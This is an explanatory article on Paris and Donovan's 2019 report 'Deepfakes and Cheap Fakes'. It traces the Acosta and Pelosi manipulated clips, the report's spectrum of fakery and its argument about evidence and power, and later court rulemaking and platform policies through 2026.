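# "Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes": the 2019 report by Britt Paris and Joan Donovan

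## From the first deepfakes to the report, 2017 to 2019

*Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes: The Manipulation of Audio and Visual Evidence* is a report by the media researchers Britt Paris and Joan Donovan. Data & Society, a research institute in New York, published it on 18 September 2019. The report covers deceptive video and audio, which Paris and Donovan divide by how people make it. They define a deepfake as a video altered with machine learning to "hybridize or generate human bodies and faces". A cheap fake is a deceptive recording made with ordinary, accessible software or none, such as a slowed-down clip or a real scene with a false caption. They use the term audiovisual manipulation for both. They argue that successful deception never required advanced technology, and that what people accept as evidence depends on institutions and social power as well as on machines.

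Other writers define deepfakes more broadly. The UK government's *Deepfakes and Audiovisual Disinformation* (2019), published six days before the report, applies the term to any visual or audio content manipulated with advanced software, including pictures of objects and places. The forensics researcher Hany Farid, in *Creating, Using, Misusing, and Detecting Deep Fakes*, also includes text. Read literally, Paris and Donovan's definition would exclude a cloned voice on its own, although their scheme includes synthetic voices.

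Paris did the work as a postdoctoral researcher in Data & Society's Media Manipulation Initiative. Her curriculum vitae (Paris, 2020) lists that post from August 2018 to August 2019, then an assistant professorship at Rutgers University from September 2019, a few weeks before the report was published. Donovan, a sociologist, had joined the institute in 2016, according to The Harvard Crimson, and had led its project on media manipulation in 2017 and 2018. In 2019 she moved to Harvard's Shorenstein Center on Media, Politics and Public Policy to direct its Technology and Social Change project. She moved before the report came out, as the journalist Mathew Ingram described her as a researcher at the center in *Deepfakes aren't the real problem* on 27 June 2019.

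### Face swaps and a work in progress

The first widely known face-swap videos by amateurs appeared in November 2017, on a Reddit forum for people experimenting with machine-learning face replacement. A user who called himself "deepfakes", a blend of "deep learning" and "fake", pasted the faces of film actresses onto performers in pornographic videos. Samantha Cole first reported the story that December for the technology site Motherboard. According to the review essay *Your Lying Eyes*, the user told her that he had used artificial intelligence to insert the face of Gal Gadot, and he had made similar clips of Scarlett Johansson and Taylor Swift.

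Journalists soon began using the user's name for the whole genre, and concern shifted from the women in the videos to elections and the news. In their draft article *Deep Fakes*, the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron listed many possible harms, including manipulated elections, damaged diplomacy and threats to national security. Some coverage included predictions of an "information apocalypse". Paris and Donovan open their report with that phrase and ask how much of the problem is new and how much is "an old struggle for power in a new guise".

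Paris lists a talk on audiovisual manipulation in Seattle on 29 October 2018, within three months of her joining Data & Society. On 14 December she presented the project, still a work in progress, at a conference for journalists in Philadelphia. In that talk, *Britt Paris on media manipulation and the audiovisual fake* (2018), she described 50 examples of audiovisual manipulation that she had collected over about a year and sorted into six categories, the "six P's". She deliberately included many that had nothing to do with AI, to show deepfakes as one small subset of a broader and more banal field. She expected to publish in April 2019.

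The talk focused on two cases. One was the pornographic face swaps, which Paris thought would fool nobody who looked closely. The harm came from using women's identities without their consent, and the law was poorly suited to deal with it because each video combined one person's face with another's body. The other case was a clip of a CNN reporter that the White House had circulated five weeks earlier. Paris compared such videos by intent, impact and implications. The diagram in the finished report instead organises them by technique and by how many people can use it. Later readers have borrowed this diagram more readily than any other part of the report.

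The report did not come out in April. In late May, a slowed-down video of Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, spread across social media. In June, Paris and Donovan published a short version of their argument, "Beware the Cheapfakes", in the online magazine Slate. (ArtsJournal's *Worried About DeepFakes?* (2019) dates the article to 11 June; MIT's *Slowing down footage* gives 12 June.) The full report followed three months later.

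### The Acosta clip, November 2018

On 7 November 2018 Jim Acosta of CNN was questioning President Trump at a news conference when a White House intern reached for his microphone. He held on to it, his arm touched hers, and he said "Pardon me, ma'am". That night the press secretary, Sarah Sanders, tweeted a silent, zoomed-in clip in which Acosta seems to chop down on the intern's arm, and announced that the White House was suspending his press pass. Valley News (2018) counted at least 20,000 retweets and more than 2 million views for her post.

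C-SPAN had broadcast the original footage. Someone turned a few seconds of it into a GIF, a silent animation, and posted it on Twitter. Paul Joseph Watson, an editor at the conspiracy site Infowars, downloaded the GIF, zoomed in, converted it back to video and posted it two hours before Sanders did. Watson told BuzzFeed News that he had taken the GIF from the Daily Wire, a conservative site, but Paris, who traced the clip's history for her talk, named another conservative outlet, For America. Experts who compared Watson's video with Sanders's found them identical.

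It is harder to tell whether anyone sped up the arm on purpose. Broadcast video runs at 29.97 frames a second, and GIF-making tools typically cut that to between 10 and 15. At 10 frames a second, a half-second movement has five frames instead of about fifteen. The arm still takes half a second to fall, but it jumps between positions, which makes the movement look more forceful. When an editing program converts the GIF back to normal video, it has to fill the gaps by repeating or blending frames. Dan Voshart, a cinematographer who spoke to Manuela Tobias for *Fact-checking distorted video Sarah Sanders used* (2018), thought this was enough to explain what people saw. Watson denied changing the speed.

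Frame-by-frame comparison suggests instead that the clip was edited. The verification firm Storyful found repeated frames that were not in the original footage, but only at the moment of contact. A mechanical conversion would normally scatter repeated frames through the whole clip. Slate's analysts counted three, just before the arm comes down, as PetaPixel's *White House Slammed for Sharing 'Doctored' Video* (2018) reported. Abba Shapiro, a video producer who examined the clip for the Associated Press, said that frozen frames delayed the action and that the arm then moved faster than it should, keeping the clip the same length as the genuine footage, according to Sentinel Colorado. The video editor Rafael Shimunov overlaid the versions and found that the GIF matched C-SPAN's timing but Watson's video did not, which would mean the change arose when Watson made his video. This evidence does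 not prove intent, and Tobias concluded that she could not tell.

The answer matters less for Paris and Donovan's purposes than it might seem, because the people who made and spread the clip needed only a GIF maker and a file converter, and it worked because most of it was true. Jonathan Albright of Columbia University told reporters at the time that viewers trust altered real footage in a way they might not trust an invention. Thousands of people had watched the exchange live, so the alteration was quickly exposed, but Sanders stood by her statement. CNN sued, and the White House restored the pass after about two weeks.

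### The Pelosi clip, May 2019

On 22 May 2019 Pelosi said at the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, that Trump's refusal to cooperate with congressional investigators amounted to a cover-up. By the next day, altered copies of the speech that made her sound drunk were circulating on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Washington Post journalists and outside researchers found that someone had slowed the video to about 75% of its original speed and had apparently also adjusted the pitch of her voice (*Faked Nancy Pelosi videos, slowed to make her appear drunk*, 2019).

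The arithmetic shows why the second step was needed. At 75% speed, 60 seconds of speech take 60 / 0.75 = 80 seconds, so every vowel and every pause grows by a third. Simple slowing also multiplies every sound frequency by 0.75. A semitone is a twelfth of an octave, so the change in pitch is

$$12 \log_2(0.75) \approx -4.98$$

or almost exactly five semitones down. A voice at 200 hertz would drop to 150, and most listeners would hear at once that the tape was running slow. Raising the pitch again by a factor of 4/3, while leaving the timing alone, removes that clue and leaves what sounds like Pelosi's own voice, dragging. Ordinary editing software does both jobs.

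One copy, on a Facebook page called Politics WatchDog, had more than 1.4 million views and 32,000 shares when The Washington Post wrote about it. The Post also found that a YouTube channel had already slowed a different Pelosi speech earlier that month. Rudy Giuliani, the president's lawyer, tweeted a link to one of the May videos and later deleted it. That evening Trump tweeted a different video, a montage from Fox News that used choppy cuts to make Pelosi appear to stammer. Accounts of the episode often conflate the montage with the slowed video.

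YouTube took the slowed video down, but Facebook left it up, reduced its distribution and attached a notice that fact-checkers had found it misleading. Monika Bickert, a Facebook vice president, said that people should make their own informed choice about what to believe. In late June Mark Zuckerberg defended leaving the video up but admitted, as Ingram reported, that the company had been too slow to add the notice and demote the video.

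Debunking was easy here as well. News organisations had their own recordings of the speech, and Axios' *Altered Pelosi video spreading on social media* (2019) pointed out that she talks at an average speed in them. It is less clear that debunking helped. Chesney, Citron and Jurecic (2019), in *About That Pelosi Video*, noted that the Post's warning had appeared hours before Giuliani and Trump sent their tweets. They also repeated a claim by Twitter co-founder Biz Stone that only 300 people on Twitter had watched the doctored video before the press began to cover it. If Stone was right, much of the video's Twitter audience found it through reports that it was fake.

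Warning people about fakes has another drawback, which Chesney and Citron had named the liar's dividend. Once the public knows that convincing forgeries exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can call it a forgery, and some listeners will believe the claim or at least suspend judgment. The liar needs only general doubt, not an actual fake, so the dividend grows as awareness spreads, even if the number of fakes stays small. The standard early example is the 2005 *Access Hollywood* tape, in which Trump boasts of groping women. He apologised when it surfaced in 2016 and the following year suggested in private that the audio was not authentic. The disinformation researcher Renée DiResta told BuzzFeed News that by pointing to the technology, "you can impugn the integrity of the stuff that's real". Chesney and Citron developed the idea with deepfakes in mind, but it does not depend on machine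 learning.

### The spectrum

Paris and Donovan arrange the techniques of manipulation in one diagram, which they call a spectrum. From left to right, the fakes become less technically sophisticated and more of the public can make them. The diagram therefore puts skill and access on a single axis, which was reasonable in 2019, before deepfakes became cheap to make.

At the far left are performances and voices that a machine has learned to generate. The maker starts from recordings of a real person and trains software until it can produce that person saying or doing something new. Marks and Leong, in *Digital Deep Fakes*, describe the best-known method of the period, the generative adversarial network. One neural network produces fakes while a second, trained on real footage, tries to pick them out, and each failure of the first becomes a lesson for its next attempt, until the second can no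 longer tell. In 2019 this took a good deal of computing power, training data and expertise. Among the report's examples, according to TechRound, are the video in which the comedian Jordan Peele puts words into Barack Obama's mouth and the AI art of Mario Klingemann, which deceives nobody and is there because the same tools serve expression as well as fraud. Another is a June 2019 video of a synthetic Zuckerberg boasting of his power, by the artists Bill Posters and Daniel Howe with the Israeli company Canny AI. (Data & Society later corrected the report's account of who had made it.)

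Marks and Leong observe that when software generates a performance from scratch, the file has no trail of edits and there is no original to compare it with. Forensic examiners must then rely on how the face behaves, and such clues stop working over time. Early detectors looked for unnatural blinking, for example, and the makers of deepfakes then trained their systems to blink.

The next technique, face swapping, uses software to lay one person's face over another's in a real video. The Reddit videos of 2017 are the report's founding example, and by the end of 2018 consumer versions of the tools were in circulation, so swaps already took less skill to make. Swaps leave more evidence of tampering. The added face may slip when the head turns to the side, the height or build may be wrong for the supposed person, and the source video may still be online. The technique is also much older than machine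 learning. In her 2018 talk, Paris showed an image from the 2004 US election season in which someone had used Photoshop to put the faces of George W. Bush, Colin Powell and Donald Rumsfeld onto the Three Stooges.

A maker can use a lookalike without editing the footage, by filming someone who resembles the target closely enough at low resolution or in bad light. Paris and Donovan list lookalikes among the standard cheap fakes. Examining the file for tampering doesn't expose the fake, because the footage is unaltered. Investigators instead have to check the person's identity by comparing ears, scars, gait or voice, or show that the target was somewhere else.

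Speeding up or slowing down footage takes an editing program such as Adobe Premiere Pro or Sony Vegas Pro and a few minutes' practice. The Acosta and Pelosi clips are the obvious examples, but lawyers had used slowed footage long before, in the Rodney King trial. These fakes are the easiest kind to expose, because changes of speed leave repeated, missing or blended frames, pitch correction can leave traces in the sound, and comparison with an untouched recording, if one survives, proves the alteration. Marks and Leong caution that a private person targeted this way may have no second recording to show, whereas the Speaker of the House speaks in front of several cameras.

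Re-contextualizing, at the far right of the spectrum, means presenting genuine footage with a false date, place, event or meaning. The only tool it requires is a caption box. In the report's example, people in rural India circulated a video with a false account of what it showed and when, in support of rumours about child kidnapping that led to violence. Paris and Donovan write that such fakes are especially hard to detect by technical means "because there are no pixels out of order".

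Forensic software looks for inconsistencies that editing leaves in a file, such as a patch whose noise or compression differs from its surroundings, a shadow that falls the wrong way, or a break in the rhythm of the frames. A false caption leaves no such traces because it changes nothing inside the frame, so even a perfect tampering detector would correctly pass the video as authentic. Reposting compresses a file again and often strips out its date and location data, but this happens to accurately captioned videos too, so those changes don't show that a caption is false. To expose the fake, someone has to find an earlier copy or recognise a street, uniform or dialect that does not fit the story.

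Fakes are therefore harder to detect at both ends of the spectrum than in the middle, whereas the difficulty of producing them runs from one end to the other. Software and side-by-side comparison work best on the fakes in the middle. On the left, a good synthetic performance has no original to compare it with, and on the right, the viewer is already looking at the original.

### Who coined "cheap fake"

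The word "cheapfakes" appeared in print about two weeks before the Slate article and almost four months before the report, so Data & Society's summary, which credits Paris and Donovan with "coining the term", is difficult to accept as it stands. On 29 May 2019, Chesney and colleagues used the word in a headline and wrote that people "now sometimes" called less convincing frauds "cheapfakes or shallowfakes". They presented both words as already current and did not claim to have coined either. A month later, Ingram also attributed "cheapfake" and "shallowfake" to "some people", even though he cited Donovan elsewhere in the same piece.

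Paris or Donovan could still have been the first to use the word, in conversation or in an interview, and others could have picked it up from there, but no dated source shows this. In December 2018 Paris introduced the Acosta clip as "an example of audiovisual manipulation" that was not a deepfake, but she did not use the term. Her curriculum vitae lists no press appearances between that month and 12 June 2019, though Donovan also spoke to journalists and may have used the term first.

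Chesney and colleagues used "cheapfake" for a fake that is less convincing than a deepfake and relatively easy to detect. In Slate, in a passage that MIT quotes, Paris and Donovan extended the term to "nontechnical manipulations like restaging or recontextualizing existing footage". In September they wrote it as two words and placed it on the spectrum. On the available evidence, the wider meaning, which includes fakes made without software, is theirs, regardless of who used the word first.

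## The report's argument about evidence and power

Paris and Donovan needed the wider meaning of "cheap fake" because their argument concerns all recordings, including genuine ones. They begin by claiming that no recording has ever proved anything by itself. Before a video can show that a particular officer struck a particular man without cause, someone has to say where it came from, identify the people in it, vouch that nobody has altered it and explain what the movements mean. Paris and Donovan call this "social work" and argue that a recording becomes evidence only after people and institutions have done it.

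At Paris's 2018 talk, an audience member asked what reporters should do with a blurry clip in which a politician seems to use a racial slur. Paris suggested tracing the clip back through the networks that spread it, finding the source footage, working out how someone had edited it and holding the person who posted it accountable. Reporters had just done this with the Acosta video.

When a new medium arrives, nobody has yet settled who is qualified to interpret it as evidence. Police officers, engineers and academics may all offer to explain what the images show, and courts and newspapers have to decide whom to believe. New media therefore provide "new opportunities for the negotiation of expertise, and therefore power", as Paris and Donovan put it. The experts who are believed gain authority over other people's cases. If they mostly serve the powerful, the new technology strengthens the powerful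 and further exposes people whose word already counted for little. The groups Paris and Donovan name are women, people of colour and LGBTQ people. A purely technical remedy carries the same risk, because a deepfake detector also needs experts to run it and interpret its results.

Paris and Donovan take their framework from the sociology of technology. They cite *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, a 1984 article in which Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker argued that technical merit alone does not decide what an invention is for, or even whether it works. Pinch and Bijker's main example is the bicycle. Athletic young men admired the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s for its daring, while many other people thought it was just dangerous. Promoters first offered air-filled tyres as a cure for vibration, but sporting cyclists did not mind vibration and laughed at the tyres. When riders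 using the tyres began to win races, the sporting cyclists accepted them as a way to go faster, and the dispute ended without anyone changing their mind about vibration. Pinch and Bijker call the settling of a dispute like this "closure".

Paris and Donovan write that still and moving images went through "cycles of hype, panic, and closure", and that social media is now going through a faster version. This view explains why they doubted that an apocalypse was coming and why they worried about the settlement, since a dispute can close on terms that suit the groups with the most say in it. The concept is less useful for prediction. Closure is easy to recognise afterwards, but the theory gives no guarantee that every dispute will reach it and no measure of how much harm people will suffer in the meantime.

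Paris also did not think that wider access to the tools would alone produce a fair outcome. Professionals had controlled film and video for most of the twentieth century, and in the early 2000s writers such as the media scholar Henry Jenkins hoped that handheld cameras and Photoshop would give ordinary people a political voice. By 2018, Paris said, white supremacists and misogynist trolls had taken over the playful use of these tools.

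### The Rodney King trial

Paris's main historical case is an authentic video of Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King, a Black motorist, after a car chase on 3 March 1991. George Holliday filmed it from his balcony. Four officers stood trial in 1992 for assault and excessive force, and two of them also for filing false reports. According to Paris, the defence slowed the tape so that King's involuntary jerks under the blows looked like attempts to get up, and asked the officers at each point whether he was obeying the order to stay down. The jury could not agree on one count and acquitted the officers on all the others. Paris quoted a white juror who said afterwards that the slow video "made all the difference".

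The linguistic anthropologist Charles Goodwin, who analysed the testimony in *Professional Vision* (1994), puts more weight on the commentary than on the speed. The prosecution treated the tape as self-explanatory. The defence called a police sergeant, Charles Duke, as an expert on the use of force, and he divided the beating into short stretches and classified each one. He called blows an "escalation" of force and a pause a "de-escalation" in which the officers assessed whether King was still a threat. If King's body rose from the ground, Duke counted it as resistance that justified the next blows. Jurors who adopted these categories could look at the same frames as everyone else and see a police procedure.

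The jurors also saw the opening seconds of the tape, which most television broadcasts had left out, in which King gets up and moves toward an officer. One juror's remark therefore cannot show how much the slow motion contributed by itself. The trial still fits the report's argument, and Duke's role arguably strengthens the fit. Nobody disputed that the tape was genuine, and a recognised expert interpreted it for the jury. Paris and Donovan write that when such an interpreter "works in service of the powerful, power is consolidated", whatever the recording captured.

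At the officers' federal civil rights trial in 1993, prosecutors called their own police expert to interpret the tape of Rodney King's beating, and the jury convicted two of the four. This complicates Paris and Donovan's argument, because it shows that expert interpretation can also work against the police, at least when the federal government provides the expert.

### Four conclusions and some remedies

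Paris and Donovan draw four conclusions from this history:

- Decisions about what counts as evidence have been a crucial tool for defending the privilege of people who already had power.
- Only a combination of technical and social solutions can address the violence of audiovisual manipulation.
- The public cannot gain control over these technologies unless society also addresses structural inequality.
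- The violence will continue unless the groups most vulnerable to it can influence public media systems.

Paris made the point about vulnerable groups more plainly in an op-ed that month, *The deeper danger of deepfakes* (2019). She wrote that while commentators worried about elections, people were already using faked images against women, people of colour and critics of powerful systems, and that these cases got less attention because the targets did not hold high office.

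The report's policy proposals are brief. The technology site Packt Hub quotes its call for "social" policies that penalise individuals for harmful behaviour, and for federal measures that push corporations to deal with "the fallout from their massive gains". Technical tools would work alongside the legal system to limit harm, since deepfakes were not going to disappear.

A legislator could not draft a bill from this wording, because it does not specify which behaviour deserves a penalty, whether someone who shares a fake is as liable as its maker, or what companies would have to do. The report's own examples would need different laws. A law against sexual face swaps can be based on lack of consent, but a law against false captions would have to be based on intent and would soon face First Amendment objections. The fourth conclusion is even vaguer, because it does not identify who would speak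 for the vulnerable groups or which decisions they would influence.

Paris had been somewhat more concrete in her talk. She wanted technology companies to value human moderators more, who were poorly paid but brought social context to their decisions. Asked about Tumblr, which was about to ban adult content, she suspected it had chosen a blanket ban because that was cheaper than consulting experts and affected users. She also wanted regulation but had little hope of it in the next few years. Her follow-up study, *Configuring Fakes* (2021), includes a chart that sorts audiovisual fakes by method and resulting harm, drawing on more than 200 examples from 2016 to 2021.

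The report is useful for checking other people's proposals. It gives policymakers reason to ask who would operate a new safeguard, who could afford to use it, and whether it would catch slowed or misdated videos in addition to deepfakes.

### Paris's objection to verifying everything

One popular proposal was to verify every recording by attaching proof of where it came from. Paris called this push "suspect". Such a system would have to collect a great deal of information about everyone, so people would give up privacy to take part. She expected the data to give powerful organisations a fuller picture of the people they already monitored, and pointed to the harm that automated systems had done to people on social benefits. Packt Hub reports that the researchers also worried that technical fixes would give the companies building them an excuse to capture all sorts of images and create "a repository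 of online life".

How far the objection holds depends on the scheme's design. A camera can attach a cryptographic signature that reveals any later change to the file, without attaching the owner's name or requiring a central archive. Paris's criticism applies fully to a scheme that identifies the person filming, because someone who films the police would have to choose between anonymity and credibility. The report's argument is also relevant to anonymous schemes, because a person with an old phone, or with a copy that has passed through a messaging app, may have no signature to show, and viewers may come to treat its absence as suspicious.

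### Is there anything new to lose?

The philosopher Regina Rini gives a reason to expect more damage than Paris and Donovan did. People learn most of what they know from other people's testimony, and in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020) Rini argues that recordings keep this testimony honest in two ways. A recording can correct a false account after a dispute. Speakers also take more care to tell the truth because they know a recording might exist, even if nobody consults it. Convincing forgeries weaken both effects, because liars can dismiss genuine recordings as fake and people tempted to lie have less reason to fear being recorded.

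The King case partly supports her. The tape did not secure convictions in 1992, but it forced the officers to answer for what they did. Without it, their written reports would probably have stood and there might have been no trial.

Joshua Habgood-Coote, another philosopher, replies in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (2023) that the reliability of recordings has always depended on social norms as well as the camera. These norms govern how people make, edit and circulate recordings, and people who break them can lose their standing. He argues that deepfakes do not abolish these norms. He also points to the long history of faked photographs. In the 1860s, for example, William Mumler sold portraits in which a ghost seemed to stand behind the sitter. At a fraud hearing in New York in 1869, witnesses described several ways to produce the effect, but the judge released Mumler for lack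 of proof. People kept using photographs as evidence, but were more aware of what could go wrong.

Habgood-Coote's position is close to Paris and Donovan's, and it is strongest for news organisations, which have reputations to protect. It is weaker for an anonymous upload or a clip that one parent uses against another in a custody dispute, because its maker may have no professional reputation to lose. The philosopher Keith Harris, whom Mind Matters quotes, describes a change of degree. He writes that watching a video used to be a way of witnessing an event and is now more like hearing that it happened. He then calls this an oversimplification, because people have always been able to manipulate videos, and cites cheap fakes as proof.

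This history shows that deepfakes did not create the problem, but it does not show that a large fall in the cost of fakery makes little difference. Swindlers wrote letters long before email, but they wrote to far more people once each message cost almost nothing. Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, made this point about courts in Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, saying that there had always been fake evidence, "but never fake evidence that so many people could produce so convincingly". In 1990 a convincing forged film was worth making only for a large prize. If anyone can make one in minutes, it is worth making for a custody hearing or an insurance claim, where the victim may not be able to afford a forensic examiner.

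Cheap fakes already cost nothing for anyone who has suitable genuine footage, so Paris and Donovan could answer that the cost of deceiving people had little further to fall. But a false caption works only on a clip that roughly fits the lie, and there is plenty of footage of Nancy Pelosi and very little of most private citizens. Generative software removes the need for such a clip, so the fall in cost probably matters most for people outside public life, including those the report most wanted to protect.

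### How courts authenticate recordings

In *Deepest Fakes*, Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026) test the threat from deepfakes by looking at the law of evidence, which they call the area of law most directly concerned with truth. Evidence law also has written rules for much of the "social work" that Paris and Donovan describe.

In US federal courts, Rule 901 sets a low bar for authenticating a recording. The party offering it must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party says it is, but the judge does not have to believe that it is genuine. Usually a witness who was there testifies that the video shows what happened. For an unattended security camera, someone can explain how the system works. The other side may cross-examine, and the jury ultimately decides whether the recording is genuine.

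This procedure establishes where a recording came from but does little to establish what it means. The King tape would pass easily at any playback speed, as long as the lawyers disclosed the speed. A judge can exclude misleading evidence under a separate rule. However, the Visual Evidence Lab at the University of Colorado Boulder, which convened experts on the subject in April 2025, found that courts lack unified guidance on video and treat it in highly varied, potentially unfair ways.

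The procedure also relies on people to notice fakes. In a forthcoming article, Henry Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier argue that the federal rules rest on the unstated premise that judges and jurors can tell genuine from synthetic media well enough for the process to work. They call this premise the authentication illusion (Legal Theory Blog, *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion*, 2026).

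The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has been considering AI since 2023 and has drafted two rules. One of them, proposed Rule 707, covers acknowledged AI output rather than deepfakes. It applies when a party offers such output without an expert, such as a facial recognition match from an operator who merely ran the software. The committee published a version for comment in August 2025 and revised it in May 2026. Under the revision, the party would have to show that the output was reliable, which would ordinarily require an expert to explain the system, according to Jesse Furman (2026), the federal judge who chairs the committee, in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

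The other draft, Rule 901(c), does cover deepfakes. A party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If the party does so, the judge can then admit the item only if the side offering it shows that it is more likely than not authentic. A witness who says "that is what I saw" would not ordinarily be enough for this second step, because a good fake can fool the witness too.

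The first step saves the court and the proponent the time and expense of answering an unsupported claim that evidence is a deepfake. The draft does not directly address the liar's dividend, which the committee leaves to existing rules that let judges exclude unfounded attacks on evidence in general. Furman cites a case in which the judge refused to let a defendant demonstrate how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to his own case. Tech Policy Press' *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact* reports that attempts to invoke the liar's dividend in court have failed.

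Neither step would do much about cheap fakes. Draft 901(c) applies only to fabrication by generative AI, so a slowed clip or an old video with a new date would still have to meet only the ordinary low standard. The committee has considered whether to extend the draft to all AI, but that would not cover these cases either. In *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026), the commentator Markus Brinsa describes a federal case in Texas in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to an indictment. Prosecutors later dropped the case without explaining why on the docket, and the public learned of the fabrication only when the informant was sentenced for obstruction. No one has shown that AI was involved, and if it was not, the draft rule would not have helped the defendant.

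Brinsa also describes a list of eight facts that could support a challenge, proposed by the committee's reporter, Daniel Capra. They include missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps, gaps in the chain of custody and the absence of the original file. By Brinsa's count, at most two concern what a person can see or hear in the recording, and most of the others concern its history. He notes that this history usually belongs to someone. Paris had the same worry about verification in 2018. A company with a managed archive can document its footage far more easily than a tenant with a forwarded video.

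The committee has hesitated mainly because it has found so few cases. The Federal Judicial Center surveyed federal judges in January 2026, and 15 of the 931 who responded said a litigant had challenged a recording or photograph as a deepfake. The results exclude fakes that nobody noticed and cases in state courts. According to Brinsa, a Virginia judge has called family cases in state courts a hotbed for fabricated images.

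On 15 October 2026 the committee heard from a panel that included Hany Farid and staff from OpenAI and Meta. Shira Anderson, OpenAI's policy counsel, said she did not expect any scientific method to be able to detect AI images in the future. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI* (2026) reported her warning alongside the survey's small numbers. Draft 901(c) remains a working text that the committee has not approved, and Furman said the plan was to keep it ready in case it is needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that Rule 707 would not take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project.

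## Congress, platforms and lawmakers, 2020 to 2026

The report's wording reached Congress within four months. On 8 January 2020, a House subcommittee on consumer protection held a hearing on online deception. *Americans at Risk* (2020), the Benton Institute's notice of the hearing, lists the subjects as "Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes; Dark Patterns; and Social Media Bots". The first item repeats the report's title, and Donovan was one of the four witnesses. The report's influence on the rules that companies and legislators wrote afterwards is harder to establish. Several of those rules are consistent with it, but the people who wrote them had all seen the Pelosi video and could have reached the same view without reading Paris and Donovan.

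### The hearing

Donovan's written testimony, *Statement of Joan Donovan, PhD* (2019), cites the report in a footnote. The statement is dated December but discusses a video from the week before the hearing. The footnote is in her discussion of manipulated video, the last of six practices for which she wanted "regulatory guardrails". The other five were the trade in fake accounts, advertising products that push misinformation, coordinated harassment, fundraising by impostors and the promotion of bogus health treatments. She wrote that she and Paris considered cheap fakes "a wider threat" than deepfakes. Her newest example was a clip of Joe Biden, cut from a longer recording so that he seemed to endorse a white supremacist talking point. She said platforms had refused to remove it because the underlying footage was unaltered.

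Donovan's main proposal was that Congress deal with amplification separately from content. She told the subcommittee that the real problem was often how many people a false post could reach. Regulators would look at how advertising, fake accounts and recommendation systems carry a post beyond its author's contacts. She thought this approach would ease some worries about free expression. When Representative Yvette Clarke asked what could be done about cheap fakes, Donovan suggested labels, cooperation between governments, and early review by platforms when a post suddenly gains, say, 500,000 views. These ideas were more concrete than the remedies in the report.

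Monika Bickert of Facebook came to defend a rule the company had announced two days earlier. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook announces ban on manipulated media* (2020) reproduces the text. Facebook would remove a video only if the editing was likely to mislead an average person into thinking that someone "said words that they did not actually say" and the video was a product of artificial intelligence or machine learning. In her written statement, *Testimony of Monika Bickert* (2020), she said the rule targeted "the most sophisticated attempts to mislead people". The rule did not cover satire or merely spliced videos, but Facebook's outside fact-checkers could still rate them. Facebook would show videos rated false to fewer people and cover them with a warning screen.

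Jan Schakowsky, who chaired the hearing, called the rule "wholly inadequate" because it would have done nothing about the Pelosi video. Bickert confirmed that the new rule did not cover the video, and that it applied to invented speech but not altered images. Darren Soto asked why Facebook did not take the video down. Bickert repeated her 2019 defence that informed viewers could judge for themselves. She conceded, as Zuckerberg had, that Facebook had been slow, and said the label could have been clearer. Jerry McNerney asked for an independent audit of Facebook's work against disinformation by June, and Bickert offered only to follow up.

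Other members worried about limits on speech. Larry Bucshon asked who the "average person" in the rule was, and objected to companies or the government deciding what was true. Greg Walden pointed out that the First Amendment protects vigorous speech even when it is inaccurate.

Schakowsky also asked Donovan whether there was any reason to treat deepfakes and cheap fakes differently. Donovan said she understood the need for separate policies but complained that platforms enforced their rules on cheap fakes unevenly. She was asking for attention to both, which is compatible with having separate policies.

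The printed record of that day, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Americans at Risk* (2021), shows that six members used "cheap fake" or a variant of it, but that nobody named the report aloud. Donovan came closest when she mentioned an argument she had made with "my coresearcher Britt Paris". Schakowsky then credited Donovan with saying that cheap fakes were "more prevalent", but Donovan did not claim this in her statement.

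The subcommittee added four documents to the record, and the report was not among them. One was a paper by Jeffrey Westling of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. In his covering letter, Westling (2020) agreed with Paris and Donovan that deepfakes belong to a long history of deception and that the focus on them distracts from cruder fakes, but he drew nearly the opposite conclusion about policy. He expected society to adapt without much help and wanted any new law to address only actual harms. The report's history of panics can therefore be used to argue for less regulation as well as for more.

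Adam Schiff, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, also used the term outside the hearing. He praised Facebook's rule but said he would watch how the company handled "so-called 'cheapfakes'", according to Biometric Update's *House Intelligence Committee chairman praised Facebook policy on deepfakes*.

### Two platforms, two tests

Facebook's 2020 rule banned an AI face swap only if it made someone appear to say words they had never said. A silent swap that placed a politician at a riot would have been allowed under the rule, and a pornographic swap violated Facebook's separate ban on nudity. A slowed video of a politician stayed up, subject to fact-checking. Bickert argued in her announcement, quoted in Hyperallergic's *Critics Say Facebook's Measures to Limit Manipulated Videos Are Insufficient* (2020), that a removed video would still be available elsewhere on the internet, without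 a label.

Twitter announced a different test on 4 February 2020. Roth and Achuthan, who wrote the company's announcement, listed three questions:

- Has someone significantly altered or fabricated the media?
- Is the user sharing it deceptively?
- Is it likely to cause serious harm, such as violence or voter suppression?

Twitter could label deceptively altered media and could remove it if it was likely to cause harm. Alterations included changes to "composition, sequence, timing, or framing". Yoel Roth, Twitter's head of site integrity, told Reuters that the company would look at the outcome, not at how someone had achieved it (Paul, 2020, *Twitter to label deepfakes and other deceptive media*). The slowed Pelosi video would get a label but stay up, according to Axios' *Twitter sets high bar for taking down deepfakes* (2020). Twitter would apply the same three questions to a face swap.

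Twitter's approach is close to Paris and Donovan's, but Twitter did not mention them in its announcement. It credited more than 6,500 responses to a public consultation and a group of unnamed experts. Nearly nine in ten people surveyed found warning labels acceptable, while only 55 percent of Americans surveyed found it acceptable to remove all misleading altered media. The consultation therefore explains Twitter's preference for labels at least as well as Paris and Donovan's report does.

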